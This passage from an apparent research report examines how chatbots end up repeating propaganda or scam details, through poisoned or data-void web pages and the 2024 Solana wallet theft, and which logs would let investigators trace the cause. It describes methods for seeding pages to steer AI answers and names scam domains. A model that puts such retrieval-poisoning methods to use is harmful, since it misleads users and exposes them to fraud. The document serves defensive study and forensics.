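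The team accepts that a campaign could aim at data voids, and filling one is itself a way to manipulate answers. A page on a subject that nobody else has covered is enough, without a hacked site or special code. This is especially easy with an invented event, which creates its own void because reporters don't usually write about things that haven't happened. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) commissioned, gives the example of Russia's supposed capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says that the capture never took place and that only Russian state-aligned sites reported it.

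A page that someone published to groom AI models can also have reached the answer because of a data void. Alyukov and colleagues have good evidence about how pages reach answers, but that evidence can't rule out the purpose NewsGuard alleges.

Their better argument against that purpose is that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, while someone targeting data voids would be more selective.

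#### What would settle it

Researchers could test that argument by comparing the network's articles with everything published by the sources it copies. If the network reproduces those sources' stories in proportion, it probably isn't choosing subjects because they lack coverage. If it favours stories that no one else has covered, or rewrites them as answers to likely questions, deliberate targeting becomes more likely. TigerWeb's internal instructions would be better evidence than this comparison.

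To measure the network's effect, researchers need to instead block its pages and ask the same questions again. GDI ran a similar test on Claude, using a list of 191 sites that GDI linked to hostile states. Claude's searches returned those sites for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for one with it. But Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 answers without the block and 13 with it, which is too close to show a difference in such a small sample. Other pages may have carried the same claims. NewsGuard had warned that this would happen if companies blocked only the Pravda sites.

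Neither test shows whether the network has affected what models learn in training, which is what "grooming" often means. To find out, researchers would have to turn off web search and compare model versions trained before and after a particular false story first appeared.

### What later audits add

Later audits suggest that the Pravda network supplies few of the sources chatbots cite. Maristany de las Casas (2025) collected 300 answers from four chatbots in five languages for *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. About 18% of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, ranging from 11% for neutral questions to 24% for those that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. Only two links led to the Pravda network. He concluded that researchers had too little access to data to assess whether grooming was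 happening on a large scale.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, also found that the Pravda network was a minor source. It analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network made up only 1% of those citations, while openly Russian state media and institutions made up most of them.

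The citations didn't increase before the election, and the researchers concluded that how the assistants chose sources mattered more than coordinated interference. This is reasonable evidence against a campaign timed for the election. But citations could also stay flat if a network published at a constant rate all year, or if it tried to influence AI and mostly failed.

Their study also raises a problem for the data-void explanation, because hostile-state sources were cited most often on well-documented topics. This may be because a topic can be well covered in Latvian or English but have much less independent coverage in Russian. The result is also about citations rather than false claims, and the answers were generally factual.

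Estimates of how often chatbots repeat propaganda depend heavily on the questions asked. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a test in which five models gave nearly 90,000 answers to 6,000 questions. Fewer than 10% of the answers aligned with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about known data voids, and about 70% of their answers repeated a contested or false claim. When Claude repeated such a claim, it also flagged or contradicted it 60% of the time, while Mistral did so 20% of the time.

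Another audit, by the British think tank Demos, focused on claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified the claims, and 52% directly refuted them. Demos chose claims from a known propaganda source, so the one-in-six figure, like GDI's 70%, is a poor guide to how models answer ordinary questions.

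Comparing AI answers with ordinary search results can help show whether AI systems are especially vulnerable. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard used 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left a false story unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, though AI summaries in search engines did worse than those results. For the most part, the AI answers cited state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results did. We would expect a larger difference if propagandists had found a way to reach chatbots that didn't also work on search engines.

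### Planting a harmless page

Researchers can avoid guessing about an author's purpose by publishing a false page themselves. They then know when it appeared and why, and they can invent details that exist nowhere else. Liu, Hong and colleagues did this to test ten AI search platforms. The BBC journalist used a simpler version, a blog post, to get ChatGPT to repeat a false boast.

A stronger version includes a control group. Suppose researchers invent 20 museums, give each a founding year, and ask a chatbot about all of them. They then choose ten at random, publish a page about each, and ask again a week later. If the chatbot now gives the planted year for eight of the published museums and none of the others, the pages almost certainly caused those answers. If publication had no effect, the chance of all eight falling in the published group would be about 1 in 2,800.

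An investigator of a real scam can't do this, because the scammer chose what to publish and where. The same number may already be on other pages, and the search results may have changed before the investigation began. Even if removing the page changes the answer, that shows only that the page contributed to it. It doesn't show who wrote the page or why, which researchers already know when they plant a page themselves.

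Planted pages could also test Aurascape's claim about layout. Researchers could describe half of their invented museums in a question-and-answer format and half in ordinary paragraphs, then record how each page ranked in ordinary search. If the chatbot used the question-and-answer pages more often than ordinary pages of the same rank, the format itself would have an effect on AI systems. This result wouldn't show why the airline scammers chose the format, since it also helps them in Google's drop-down boxes.

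Planted details are more likely to appear in answers about invented subjects, because those subjects are data voids by design. A false number for a large airline has to compete with many pages that list the real one. In Liu, Hong and colleagues' test, the planted details appeared far less often in answers about a matter of opinion that other people had already written about than in answers about the invented concept. To estimate the risk for real companies, researchers would have to plant details about subjects with different amounts of existing coverage. Those details would have to be harmless, because some chatbots keep citing deleted pages.

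## The Solana wallet theft of 2024, examined cause by cause

In November 2024 a cryptocurrency trader lost about $2,500 after running code that ChatGPT had written for him. The theft later prompted Chen and colleagues to build Scam2Prompt. Most of the public evidence points to a web search as the cause, rather than the poisoned training data that several commentators blamed.

### The conversation

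The trader, who posted on X as r_cky0, asked ChatGPT for a Python script to buy a particular token. Chen and colleagues reproduce extracts from the chat. ChatGPT first wrote a script for the Ethereum blockchain. When he said he needed one for Solana, a different blockchain, it wrote a general Solana script. Neither script contained scam addresses. He then said the script had to buy tokens from Pump.fun, a popular trading platform on Solana.

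The third script sent its order to api[.]solanaapis[.]com/pumpfun/buy, along with his wallet's private key, a secret code that gives anyone who has it full control of the wallet. The script had errors, so he pasted the error messages into the chat, and ChatGPT helped him fix the script over several rounds. Someone emptied the wallet within 30 minutes of his running the final version. heise online's *ChatGPT* notes that he used his main wallet, when he should have tested the code with a separate one.

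Legitimate trading services never ask for a private key. The user's computer signs each transaction with the key, and the service receives only the signature. But Pump.fun had no official API (an interface that lets programs send it orders), and the legitimate third-party services took more work to set up. The topic of his request was therefore close to a data void, and a scam offering a simple API had little competition.

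### The rival explanations

Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, called the theft an "AI poisoning attack". Azuma (2024), in *I never expected that AI stole my wallet*, took this to mean ChatGPT had probably learned the phishing material in training. heise online also blamed the training data. Another security firm, Scam Sniffer, said the case showed how scammers pollute training data. It pointed to a GitHub user called "solanaapisdev" who had created several repositories (online folders of code) in the preceding months.

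CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* reported both firms' views, but its editor disagreed with them in an added note. The editor had noticed a "sources" section in the victim's screenshot and concluded that ChatGPT had found the API through a web search. The editor therefore called the incident a failure to recognise scam links and said it did not seem to be AI poisoning.

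The editor had good reason to dispute the route, but a search doesn't rule out deliberate poisoning, because the scammers may have planted the pages for ChatGPT to find.

Chen and colleagues present the theft as an example of a model absorbing scam material in training and reproducing it, but their study excludes harmful content that comes from search engines. If ChatGPT found the address by searching, the case that motivated the study falls outside its scope, though that wouldn't change the results of their audit.

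### When the address first existed

According to CryptoSlate, Yu said that someone had registered the scam domain two months before the theft, which would be around September 2024. Chen and colleagues list GPT-4o's training cutoff as October 2023. If both dates are right, GPT-4o can't have learned the address during its main training.

The exact model is uncertain because BornCity's *ChatGPT* (2024) calls it "ChatGPT 4.0", which could mean GPT-4 or GPT-4o. But the date test doesn't depend much on the version, since even the one OpenAI released two months after the theft had a cutoff before the reported registration. devicebase's *Deeper understanding and analysis of image uploads* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's January 2025 release note, which says that GPT-4o's cutoff in ChatGPT moved from November 2023 to June 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT with new feature and new GPT-4o model*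 also reports the June 2024 date.

The registration date is less certain, because CryptoSlate relies on Yu for it and doesn't cite a registry record. The domain could also have had an earlier owner. But Pump.fun opened only in January 2024, so a model whose training data stopped in October or November 2023 couldn't have learned about any service for trading on it. This supports the date test even if Yu was wrong about the domain.

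Scam Sniffer's evidence has the same problem with dates, because repositories created in the months before November 2024 were probably too new for GPT-4o's main training data. They could have affected later models, or an answer that drew on a web search. Fine-tuning on newer text is the main remaining way GPT-4o could have learned the address, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

### What the sources panel can show

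ChatGPT could search the web at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) announced an improved search feature on 31 October, three weeks before the theft, and said that ChatGPT would choose when to use it. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that a "Sources" button below each search answer showed the web pages ChatGPT had used, and that the feature ran on a customised version of GPT-4o. A sources panel in the screenshot is therefore good evidence of a search, and some evidence that the model was a version of GPT-4o.

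It is weaker evidence about where the address came from, because the search may have run on a different turn. After the third script introduced the address, every later answer had that address in its context. If ChatGPT searched only while fixing the errors, it could have copied the address from its own earlier script. The extracts that Chen and colleagues published don't show which turn had the panel. They are also heavily shortened, so the missing search markers aren't evidence that ChatGPT didn't search.

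The victim's account type also matters. Fortune's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT internet search to all users* (2024) reports that only paying subscribers had the new search feature until mid-December. News reports of the theft don't mention whether he was a subscriber. A free account would make a search less likely but wouldn't rule it out, since OpenAI described the feature as an improvement on ChatGPT's earlier search.

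Chen and colleagues cite a public link to the full conversation and an archived copy. The most useful details to check there are whether the answer that introduced the address has a sources panel and whether any listed page contains the address.

### AI systems or programmers?

The scam's documentation offered to "buy tokens from the latest bonding curves on Pump.fun using SolanaAPIs", and Chen and colleagues point out that the victim's request had the same key terms. This overlap could explain why a search would find the page, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT read it. A better test would be to compare the script with the documentation. If both used the same path and the same unusual field names, ChatGPT would almost certainly have copied them.

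The wording may also be newer than the theft. Chen and colleagues cite an archived copy of the documentation from July 2025, hosted on solanaapis[.]net, the domain to which the scam had moved by August 2025.

The scammers promoted their API widely on sites that programmers use. Chen and colleagues list GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium, and Netcraft found blog tutorials, forum posts and dozens of GitHub repositories promoting it. Several fake accounts, with detailed biographies and believable coding activity, shared a project called Moonshot-Volume-Bot that contained the malicious API. Netcraft also found the API at a second address, api[.]primeapis[.]com.

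Netcraft says these accounts were "crafted to be indexed by AI training pipelines", but offers no evidence of that purpose. They could also have been meant to persuade human programmers, since a detailed biography makes a repository look trustworthy and a tutorial is an ordinary way to promote an API. Netcraft found at least five people who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of being built with AI coding tools. This doesn't show that an AI system recommended the malicious code, because programmers who use such tools can still paste in code from GitHub by hand.

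Later reports repeated Netcraft's claim without adding evidence about the target. Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025) described an effort to poison AI coding assistants. SC Media wrote that the campaign targeted the assistants' training data or search functions, without specifying which.

The promotion may also have been search manipulation, but none of these sources reports how the pages ranked.

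### Comparing four explanations

The evidence can be combined by estimating how likely each observation would be under each explanation. In this comparison, ChatGPT may have:

- retrieved a page whose authors were aiming at AI systems, perhaps as well as programmers;
- retrieved a page whose authors were aiming only at programmers;
- learned the address in training, whatever its authors' purpose;
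- made the address up, and a scammer happened to own it or had registered it because chatbots kept inventing it.

All the percentages in the table are illustrative. They assume a theft occurred, so the address must belong to a scammer under every explanation. The first three rows give the chance of each observation. The remaining rows give the probability of each explanation, assuming all four were equally likely at the start.

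| | Retrieved, aimed at AI | Retrieved, aimed only at programmers | Learned in training | Made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported registration is later than the cutoff | 80% | 80% | 2% | 80% |
| Screenshot has a sources panel | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Promoted documentation matches the request | 60% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| **Result with all three observations** | 53% | 44% | 0.2% | 2% |
| **Result without the sources panel** | 49% | 41% | 1% | 8% |
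| **Result without the registration date** | 49% | 41% | 9% | 2% |

The first result comes from multiplying the three chances in each column. The first column gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.432, and the products for all four columns add up to 0.810, so the first explanation's share is 0.432 / 0.810, or 53%. This method assumes that, under any one explanation, the observations don't affect each other.

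The 2% allows for fine-tuning on newer text or a mistake in the reported date. The 20% allows for a search on another turn, or one that ChatGPT ran without using the results. Matching documentation is least likely if ChatGPT made the address up, because a scammer who relied on chatbots to invent it would have less need to promote it.

The registration date affects the result most. That date is 40 times as likely if ChatGPT retrieved the address as if it learned the address in training, compared with 4.5 times for the sources panel. By itself, the date lowers the probability that the address came from training from 25% to under 1%, while the panel by itself lowers it to 9%.

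Disregarding the panel lowers the combined probability of retrieval from 98% to 91%. Most of the difference goes to invention, because the date is still strong evidence against training. A model could plausibly guess "solanaapis", since it is an obvious name for a Solana API.

Yu's date could be wrong. If we raise the 2% in the table to 10% to allow for that, the probability that training was the cause is about 1% with the panel and 5% without it. If we instead keep the original table but start by assuming that training was ten times as likely as each other explanation, the results are similar, at about 2% with the panel and 9% without it.

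The two retrieval explanations remain close in probability. Pages aimed at AI have a small lead only because of the assumption that scammers targeting AI would be slightly more likely to publish and promote matching documentation (60% versus 50%). Swapping those figures would reverse the lead. Distinguishing the two explanations would take evidence of the scammers' purpose, which the full chat wouldn't provide even if it showed ChatGPT copying the address from a search result.

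The best-supported finding is therefore that ChatGPT accurately copied a scam address from a page it had retrieved, and that the promoters' target is unknown. If that is right, removing scam pages from the search index might have prevented the theft, but removing them from GPT-4o's training data wouldn't have. GitHub quickly took down a fraudulent repository after the victim reported it, according to heise online, but Netcraft later found many other copies that a search could reach.

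Azuma reports that Yu suggested ChatGPT should review the code it writes. A review that rejected any program sending a private key to a website would have caught this one, whichever of the four causes was responsible. Checking the website's address against a list of known scams would have worked only if someone had already reported the two-month-old domain.

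## What a system would have to record

In the Solana case, a record of the text in ChatGPT's context when it wrote the third script might have settled how the scam address got into the script. The public had only a screenshot and a shortened chat. If the context included a web page with the address, ChatGPT almost certainly copied it from that page. Otherwise, the address came from the model's weights or the model made it up.

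A system should save what an investigator needs to trace a false statement in an answer. The investigator first has to establish whether the statement was already in the context when the model wrote its answer. If it was, they need to know which part of the context contained it and how it got there. If it wasn't, they need to know whether the model had learned it or made it up. They also need to check whether the model gives the same answer again under the same conditions.

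### Ten records

| Record | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|
| Model version and training cutoff | Content the model could have learned in its main training, and content too new for that |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | A statement the chatbot's operator supplied, and one the model found or made up |
| User's message and stored memory | Content that came from the user or an earlier conversation, and content from a search |
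| Search queries issued | An answer written without a search, and one written after it |
| Full ranked results | A page that outranked better ones, and a page that had no competition |
| Page text as fetched, with time and hash | Accurate repetition and misquotation; a page that changed later, and one that never contained the claim |
| Assembled context | Content the model had in front of it, and content it learned or made up |
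| Sampling settings, such as temperature | An answer the model nearly always gives, and an unusual one that came up by chance (when combined with a replay) |
| Token probabilities | A guess, and a statement the model was confident about |
| Citations shown | Sources the user saw, and sources the model had |

The page text and the context are separate records because software often shortens pages before giving them to the model. A page can appear in the search results without reaching the context, and an excerpt that does reach it may leave out the part of the page that reveals a scam.

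The system prompt matters because an operator can put a false or outdated phone number in it, or an instruction that distorts answers. Ezell and colleagues describe how, in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt. Someone who saw only Grok's answers could easily have blamed the training data.

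A system would have to record when and how it saved each memory, since the memory may have come from either the user or a link.

The record of ranked results should include pages the model never opened. Suppose the chatbot took the number from the page ranked second. If the airline's own page on name corrections ranked ninth, the investigator has a reason to look for search manipulation. If no other result mentioned name corrections, the second-ranked page may have ranked well because of a data void, meaning that few pages covered the topic.

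Recorded token probabilities give evidence of guessing without a new request to the model, even after the company retires it. If a phone number takes up four tokens and the model gave each a probability of 97%, it had an 89% chance of writing that number. If it gave each one 20%, the chance was about 0.2%, so the model was probably choosing among many numbers. Token probabilities don't distinguish copying from learning, because a model can be confident in either case. It can also be confident about a number it makes up every time.

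### One incident with more and more records

Suppose Farah asks a chatbot how to correct a misspelt name on her ticket. It tells her to call the airline's name-correction desk on 555-0142. She calls, reaches a scammer and loses money. The table shows how the investigation progresses as the chatbot's developer hands over more records.

| Records so far | What the investigator finds | What remains open |
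|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The number reaches a scammer | All four causes |
| Citations added | The answer cites the airline's contact page and a travel blog; a week later, neither contains the number | All four causes, though invention now looks likely |
| Context added | An excerpt from an uncited PDF on a university website gives the number as the airline's; the message, memory and system prompt don't contain it | Whether the model needed the excerpt or had also learned the number; why the PDF exists |
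| Saved pages and ranked results added | The full PDF gives the same number for 30 airlines, and it ranked above the airline's own page | Whether the model needed the excerpt; whether the PDF's author was aiming at AI systems |
| Replay added | The model gives the number in 19 of 20 replays with the excerpt and in none of 20 without it | Whether the author was aiming at AI systems |

The citations hindered the investigation for a while. An investigator who stopped at that point would probably have reported that the chatbot made the number up, and the PDF would have stayed in the search results.

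The context was the most useful addition because it contained the false number and narrowed the number's possible source to one excerpt. The complete PDF added evidence of an organised scam. With all the records, the investigator can conclude that the chatbot accurately repeated a number from a retrieved page, and that search manipulation probably helped the page to rank, but still can't say whether the author was trying to influence AI systems.

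### Why citations are weak evidence

A citation can mislead an investigator in two ways. The cited page may not support the claim. If the page does support it, the model may still have taken the claim from somewhere else.

Xu and colleagues found the first problem in about 11% of the claims they checked in Google's AI Overviews. In such cases, the system may still have retrieved the right page. Zhan and colleagues tested research agents, mostly on hard tasks. With the worst agent, someone who opened only the cited pages would miss a supporting page for about one claim in five.

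It is harder to measure whether a model used the page it cited. A model can learn a fact in training, write it from memory and cite a retrieved page that happens to agree. The citation would then be correct, but removing the page wouldn't change the answer. As a rough guide, AI search platforms cited Liu, Hong and colleagues' planted articles on the invented concept about twice as often as they repeated the invented details, though they may have used the articles in other ways.

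Citations also vary by chance, as Selvam and Ghosh's replays showed. Farah's chatbot might have cited the PDF if she had asked again.

A developer should still save the citations, since they show what the user saw and could have checked. If an answer cites the airline's own website beside a scammer's number, the citation may help explain why the user trusted the number.

### Replaying an answer

In a replay, the investigator runs the same version of the model on the saved context, with the same settings, to generate the answer again. The investigator can then run a removal test on the saved context to see whether a particular page made a difference. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that even well-preserved evidence may not reproduce the original behaviour. The result can depend on the model version, the random seed, the retrieved material, the state of any tools and "hidden model routing",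 in which a provider sends requests to different models without telling the user.

#### Random sampling

The seed is the number that starts the model's random choices. Saving it helps to reproduce an answer but doesn't guarantee an identical one. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for logging requests to AI models, describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result.

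The investigator therefore has to count answers over many replays. In Farah's case, the model gave the number in 19 of 20 replays with the excerpt and in none of 20 without it, which is strong evidence that the excerpt caused the answer. It doesn't show that the model could never give the number without the excerpt. If the model did so 14% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance that the number wouldn't appear in any of 20 replays.

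A rare answer is harder to reproduce. If the original context produces the false number in only 1 in 20 attempts, on average, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in 20 replays. You would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A few failed replays therefore don't show that the user's complaint was false.

#### Changed models

Nobody can properly replay an answer after the developer has updated or deleted the model, unless the developer kept that version's weights and the software that ran them. This takes less storage than it might seem, because one copy of the weights is enough for every answer that version produced.

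Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation" to deal with silent updates, which an outside investigator can't see. This would be a verifiable, timestamped record linking an answer to the model version, settings, retrieved material and serving environment that produced it. They list it as a missing capability, so for now an outsider usually has to trust the provider about which version gave the answer.

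#### Changed pages

A replay from a saved context isn't affected by changes to the web, because the investigator doesn't search again. But it tests only the last step, in which the model writes the answer. If the investigator starts earlier, the model may write a different search query, and the log won't contain results for it. Running the new query live would return today's pages, which may have changed since the original answer.

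In Farah's case, the replay shows that the model usually repeats the number when it has the PDF excerpt. But to estimate how many other users' searches would have found the PDF, the investigator would also need logs of similar questions from the same few days.

### What a hash can prove

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte hash however long the file is.

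If the log contains the hash of the PDF the chatbot fetched, an investigator can check it against a copy in a web archive. A copy with the same hash is the same file. If the live PDF has a different hash, it has changed since the chatbot fetched it, but the hashes don't show whether the owner replaced the phone number or only corrected a spelling mistake.

An investigator needs a saved copy of the text to replay the answer, restore a deleted page or recover anything more than a small change. For a small change, a hash can sometimes help. If the live PDF now has a different phone number, the investigator can replace it with 555-0142 and calculate the hash again. A match with the recorded hash would prove that the PDF used to contain that number, but this works only if nothing else in the file has changed.

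A developer should hash both the original file and the text given to the model. Software that converts a PDF or web page into plain text may alter spacing or drop a table, so a later conversion may not match the earlier one even if the original file hasn't changed.

The hash alone also doesn't prove when someone calculated it. A company could edit a saved page, calculate a new hash and replace the old one. If the company had sent the original hash to an outside timestamping service on the day of the answer, an investigator could detect the change. Even then, the timestamp would prove only that the file existed by that time, not that the chatbot had used it.

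### How much storage the records need

If a very large service gives a billion answers a day, and each answer draws on ten pages with 8 kilobytes of text each, the page text takes up 10 × 8 kilobytes × 1 billion, or 80 terabytes a day. This estimate is generous because many chatbot answers don't involve a search. The other rows in the table also use assumed sizes.

| Record | Assumed size for each answer | Total for a day |
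|---|---|---|
| Page text | Ten pages of 8 kilobytes | 80 terabytes |
| Ranked results | Three queries, 20 results each, 100 bytes per result | 6 terabytes |
| Message, memory, settings, citations and answer | 4 kilobytes | 4 terabytes |
| Token probabilities | 500 tokens, 4 bytes each | 2 terabytes |
| Page hashes | Ten hashes of 32 bytes | 0.3 terabytes |
| **Total** | About 92 kilobytes | About 92 terabytes |

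If the service records which excerpts it used and in what order, it can rebuild the assembled context from the saved pages and doesn't need to store it separately. Many users share the same system prompt, so the service needs only one copy of each version.

Keeping all this for 30 days would take about 2,800 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, one copy would cost about $55,000 a month. Removing duplicates would reduce that, because many questions lead to the same pages. If 90% of the pages were identical to ones already saved, the daily total would fall to about 20 terabytes and the monthly cost to about $12,000. Backups, security and searching the records would cost extra, but a company that serves a billion answers a day could afford the storage.

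Saving complete web pages, with their code and images, would take far more storage. At an assumed 2 megabytes per page, the total would be 20,000 terabytes a day before removing duplicates. But the code can reveal hidden text and other signs of manipulation, so a service might still save it for some answers, such as those that contain a phone number or a payment link.

#### Full logging, sampling or waiting for a complaint

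Of these approaches, only full logging reliably preserves Farah's answer. It also requires storing every user's conversations, which creates privacy risks.

A service could instead save one in 1,000 answers, chosen at random. That would take about 92 gigabytes a day, but the sample would have only a 0.1% chance of including Farah's answer. If 200 people received the same false number, the chance of saving at least one of their answers would be 18%. Sampling is better for estimating how often a chatbot repeats scam numbers than for investigating one person's loss.

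A service that waits for a complaint before saving anything spends the least, but it will probably have lost the most useful evidence by then. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear. The assembled context comes second, after the contents of the memory on the chips that run the model, and it is usually lost with the request unless someone has logged it.

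A better approach is for the service to keep full records for a short period, delete most of them automatically, and preserve the relevant ones when a user complains. Ezell and colleagues recommend a similar policy, with a default retention period that the developer can extend for an investigation. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies.

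Keeping records for thirty days would have been enough for Alex Rivlin, who found fraudulent charges the day after his call. It might be too short for someone who orders a handbag from a fake shop and waits several weeks for it. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer retention for riskier uses, such as helping people make financial decisions. If 2% of answers contained a phone number, payment link or login address, keeping the full records of those answers for a year would take about 670 terabytes.

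### How this list compares with existing recommendations

Ezell and colleagues divide the information that developers should keep into activity logs, system documentation, and information about tools such as web browsers. OpenTelemetry defines a common format for software to log its own operation. The table compares both with the ten records.

| Record | Ezell and colleagues | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
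| Model version and cutoff | Exact version, training details and change logs | Version recommended; no field for the cutoff |
| System prompt | Yes | Optional |
| User's message and stored memory | Yes | Optional, as part of the model's input |
| Search queries | Yes, as requests to a tool | Optional |
| Full ranked results | Whatever the tool returned | Optional; an identifier and score are enough |
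| Page text, time and hash | Text and timestamps, but no hash | Text optional, as tool output or model input; no field for a hash |
| Assembled context | Yes, as the model's complete input | Optional |
| Sampling settings | Yes, including the seed | Temperature recommended; seed if the request includes one |
| Token probabilities | Not listed | No field |
| Citations shown | Yes, as part of the output | No separate field |

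Ezell and colleagues cover most of the list because they ask developers to save the complete inputs and outputs of both the model and the surrounding software. They also include several records that the ten omit, such as the model's reasoning trace, the notes it writes while working towards an answer. A trace could show that an agent invented a name-correction desk before it ran any search, but Ezell and colleagues caution that these notes don't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

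Their list also covers tool errors, any personal information a tool used, and the state of a tool before and after the agent acted. These matter most when an agent does more than answer a question. If an agent bought a handbag from a fake shop, for example, the contents of the shopping cart would help show what it had agreed to buy. For Farah's phone number, a record of tool errors would be more useful, because it could show that the chatbot had tried and failed to open the airline's website.

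An incident report would include only part of the material that developers are asked to save. The report would name the exact model and system version and could include a redacted log. The developer would keep the complete log for investigators who asked for it.

#### OpenTelemetry's conventions

A company can follow OpenTelemetry's conventions and still save none of the text an investigator needs. The April 2026 edition requires only the name of the operation and the provider for every request to a model. Under the conventions, software should not record instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. Recording the search query and the retrieved documents is also optional.

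When a company logs retrieved documents, each entry should contain at least an identifier and a relevance score. In Farah's case, the entry might contain "doc_456" and a score of 0.87. The company could identify the PDF from that entry only if it had kept a list matching identifiers to files, and the entry wouldn't preserve the PDF's text.

For live services that handle sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the log. This would suit an investigator, because the company could restrict access to the text and still connect it to the answer. But the April edition doesn't define a common format for these references and marks that part "TODO".

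The conventions have separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that responded, such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613". The second name is more useful to an investigator attempting a replay, but it is only as reliable as the provider's label.

OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions are still changing. The database company Greptime (2026) reported that version 1.40 added a record type for retrieval, and that the conventions were still in development in May. The *Generative AI semantic conventions* page has since been replaced by a notice that they have moved to a separate repository. The software company TrueFoundry describes the field definitions there as unreleased and still changing, and advises companies to check compatibility.

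#### ISO/IEC 24970

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a general standard for AI logs, numbered 24970. The public draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), requires organisations to choose which events to log according to risk, and to explain their criteria in the technical documentation. Possible sources of these events include communication with users and the use of "stored or external data", so a company could decide to log retrieved pages.

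VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists error codes, severity levels, recovery attempts, timestamps and component identifiers among the information the draft requires. It doesn't mention retrieved text, model settings or citations. Its emphasis on errors fits a crashed program better than Farah's case, in which the search worked and the model accurately repeated what it found.

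The draft's definition of a software error covers a false phone number, because it includes any "erroneous result" from using the software. But a chatbot can't log the error if it hasn't detected that the number is false. The draft also lists user requests and their outcomes as reasons to create a log entry. Such an entry would help with Farah's case if the company had chosen to include the context.

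The standard seems to be unfinished. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had just reached the final-draft stage, and a September listing of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still showed it as a final draft. In November, the project page of the German standards body, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, used the number "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", but it had used the same number in June, so the number doesn't show that the standard has been published. A related European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment on 28 May 2026.

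### What no log can show

A log can show what a page contained, but not whether it was true. If the PDF had listed 555-0142 as the airline's name-correction desk, and the airline had run such a desk at that number until the previous month, the log would look much the same, so the investigator would have to ask the airline.

A log also can't prove that the model had never learned the number in training. Proving that still takes a search of the training data or tests on the model.

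Missing entries can also be ambiguous. If Farah's log contained no web pages, the chatbot might not have searched, or the software might have failed to save the results. The system should therefore record when it runs no search, and count the pages it fetches so that an investigator can tell if any are missing.

The largest gap in the records is the author's motive. The chatbot's developer could save the whole PDF, its search rank and the exact time of the request, and those records would be the same whether the scammer wrote the PDF for chatbots or for people using Google. Unless the PDF contains text addressed to an AI system, evidence of the scammer's motive has to come from elsewhere.

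## Who can see the records and what the law requires

In Farah's case, the chatbot's developer handed over every record, but most victims have only the answer and its citations. The company running the chatbot has the logs, and the model's maker has the weights and training data. European law gives authorities a right to some of these records for some AI systems, but probably not for an ordinary chatbot that gives out a scammer's phone number.

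### Three levels of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by what the investigator can obtain:

- White-box access includes the model's weights, its training data and the details of how its maker trained it. Usually only the maker has this.
- Grey-box access includes the logs, system prompt, document store and records of tool use, but not the weights or training data. A company that runs a chatbot on another company's model typically has this.
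- Black-box access includes only the questions, the answers and other behaviour visible from outside. Victims and journalists have this, and so does a regulator until a company cooperates.

Real access is often patchier, because an outside search provider may hold some of the records.

Their imagined financial firm, whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, shows how access affects a finding. The firm runs the assistant on another company's model, and the assistant eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Three investigators reach different conclusions:

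| Investigator | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's maker | Training data attribution links the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples | High |
| The financial firm | The suspect document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour, and the recorded policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| The regulator | The harmful advice is systematic, but could come from the model or from the text it received | Low |

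The regulator studies a surrogate, a model that imitates the assistant. Even a good surrogate can't show whether the assistant's advice came from its training or from a document it read while answering.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun assigned these confidence levels to an invented case, and "high" seems generous. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, attribution scores often pointed to the wrong sentences, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves advise treating such results as indicators rather than proof. The firm's test shows that the document isn't enough by itself to cause the behaviour, but the firm would have to remove the document to find out whether it contributed.

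The ranking could also change depending on where the false information entered. If a false phone number is in an airline's own help article, the airline can find the article, remove it from a copy of the document store and see whether the answer changes. A model maker that examined only the model's weights would learn much less. An investigator's confidence should therefore depend on the tests they ran as well as their level of access.

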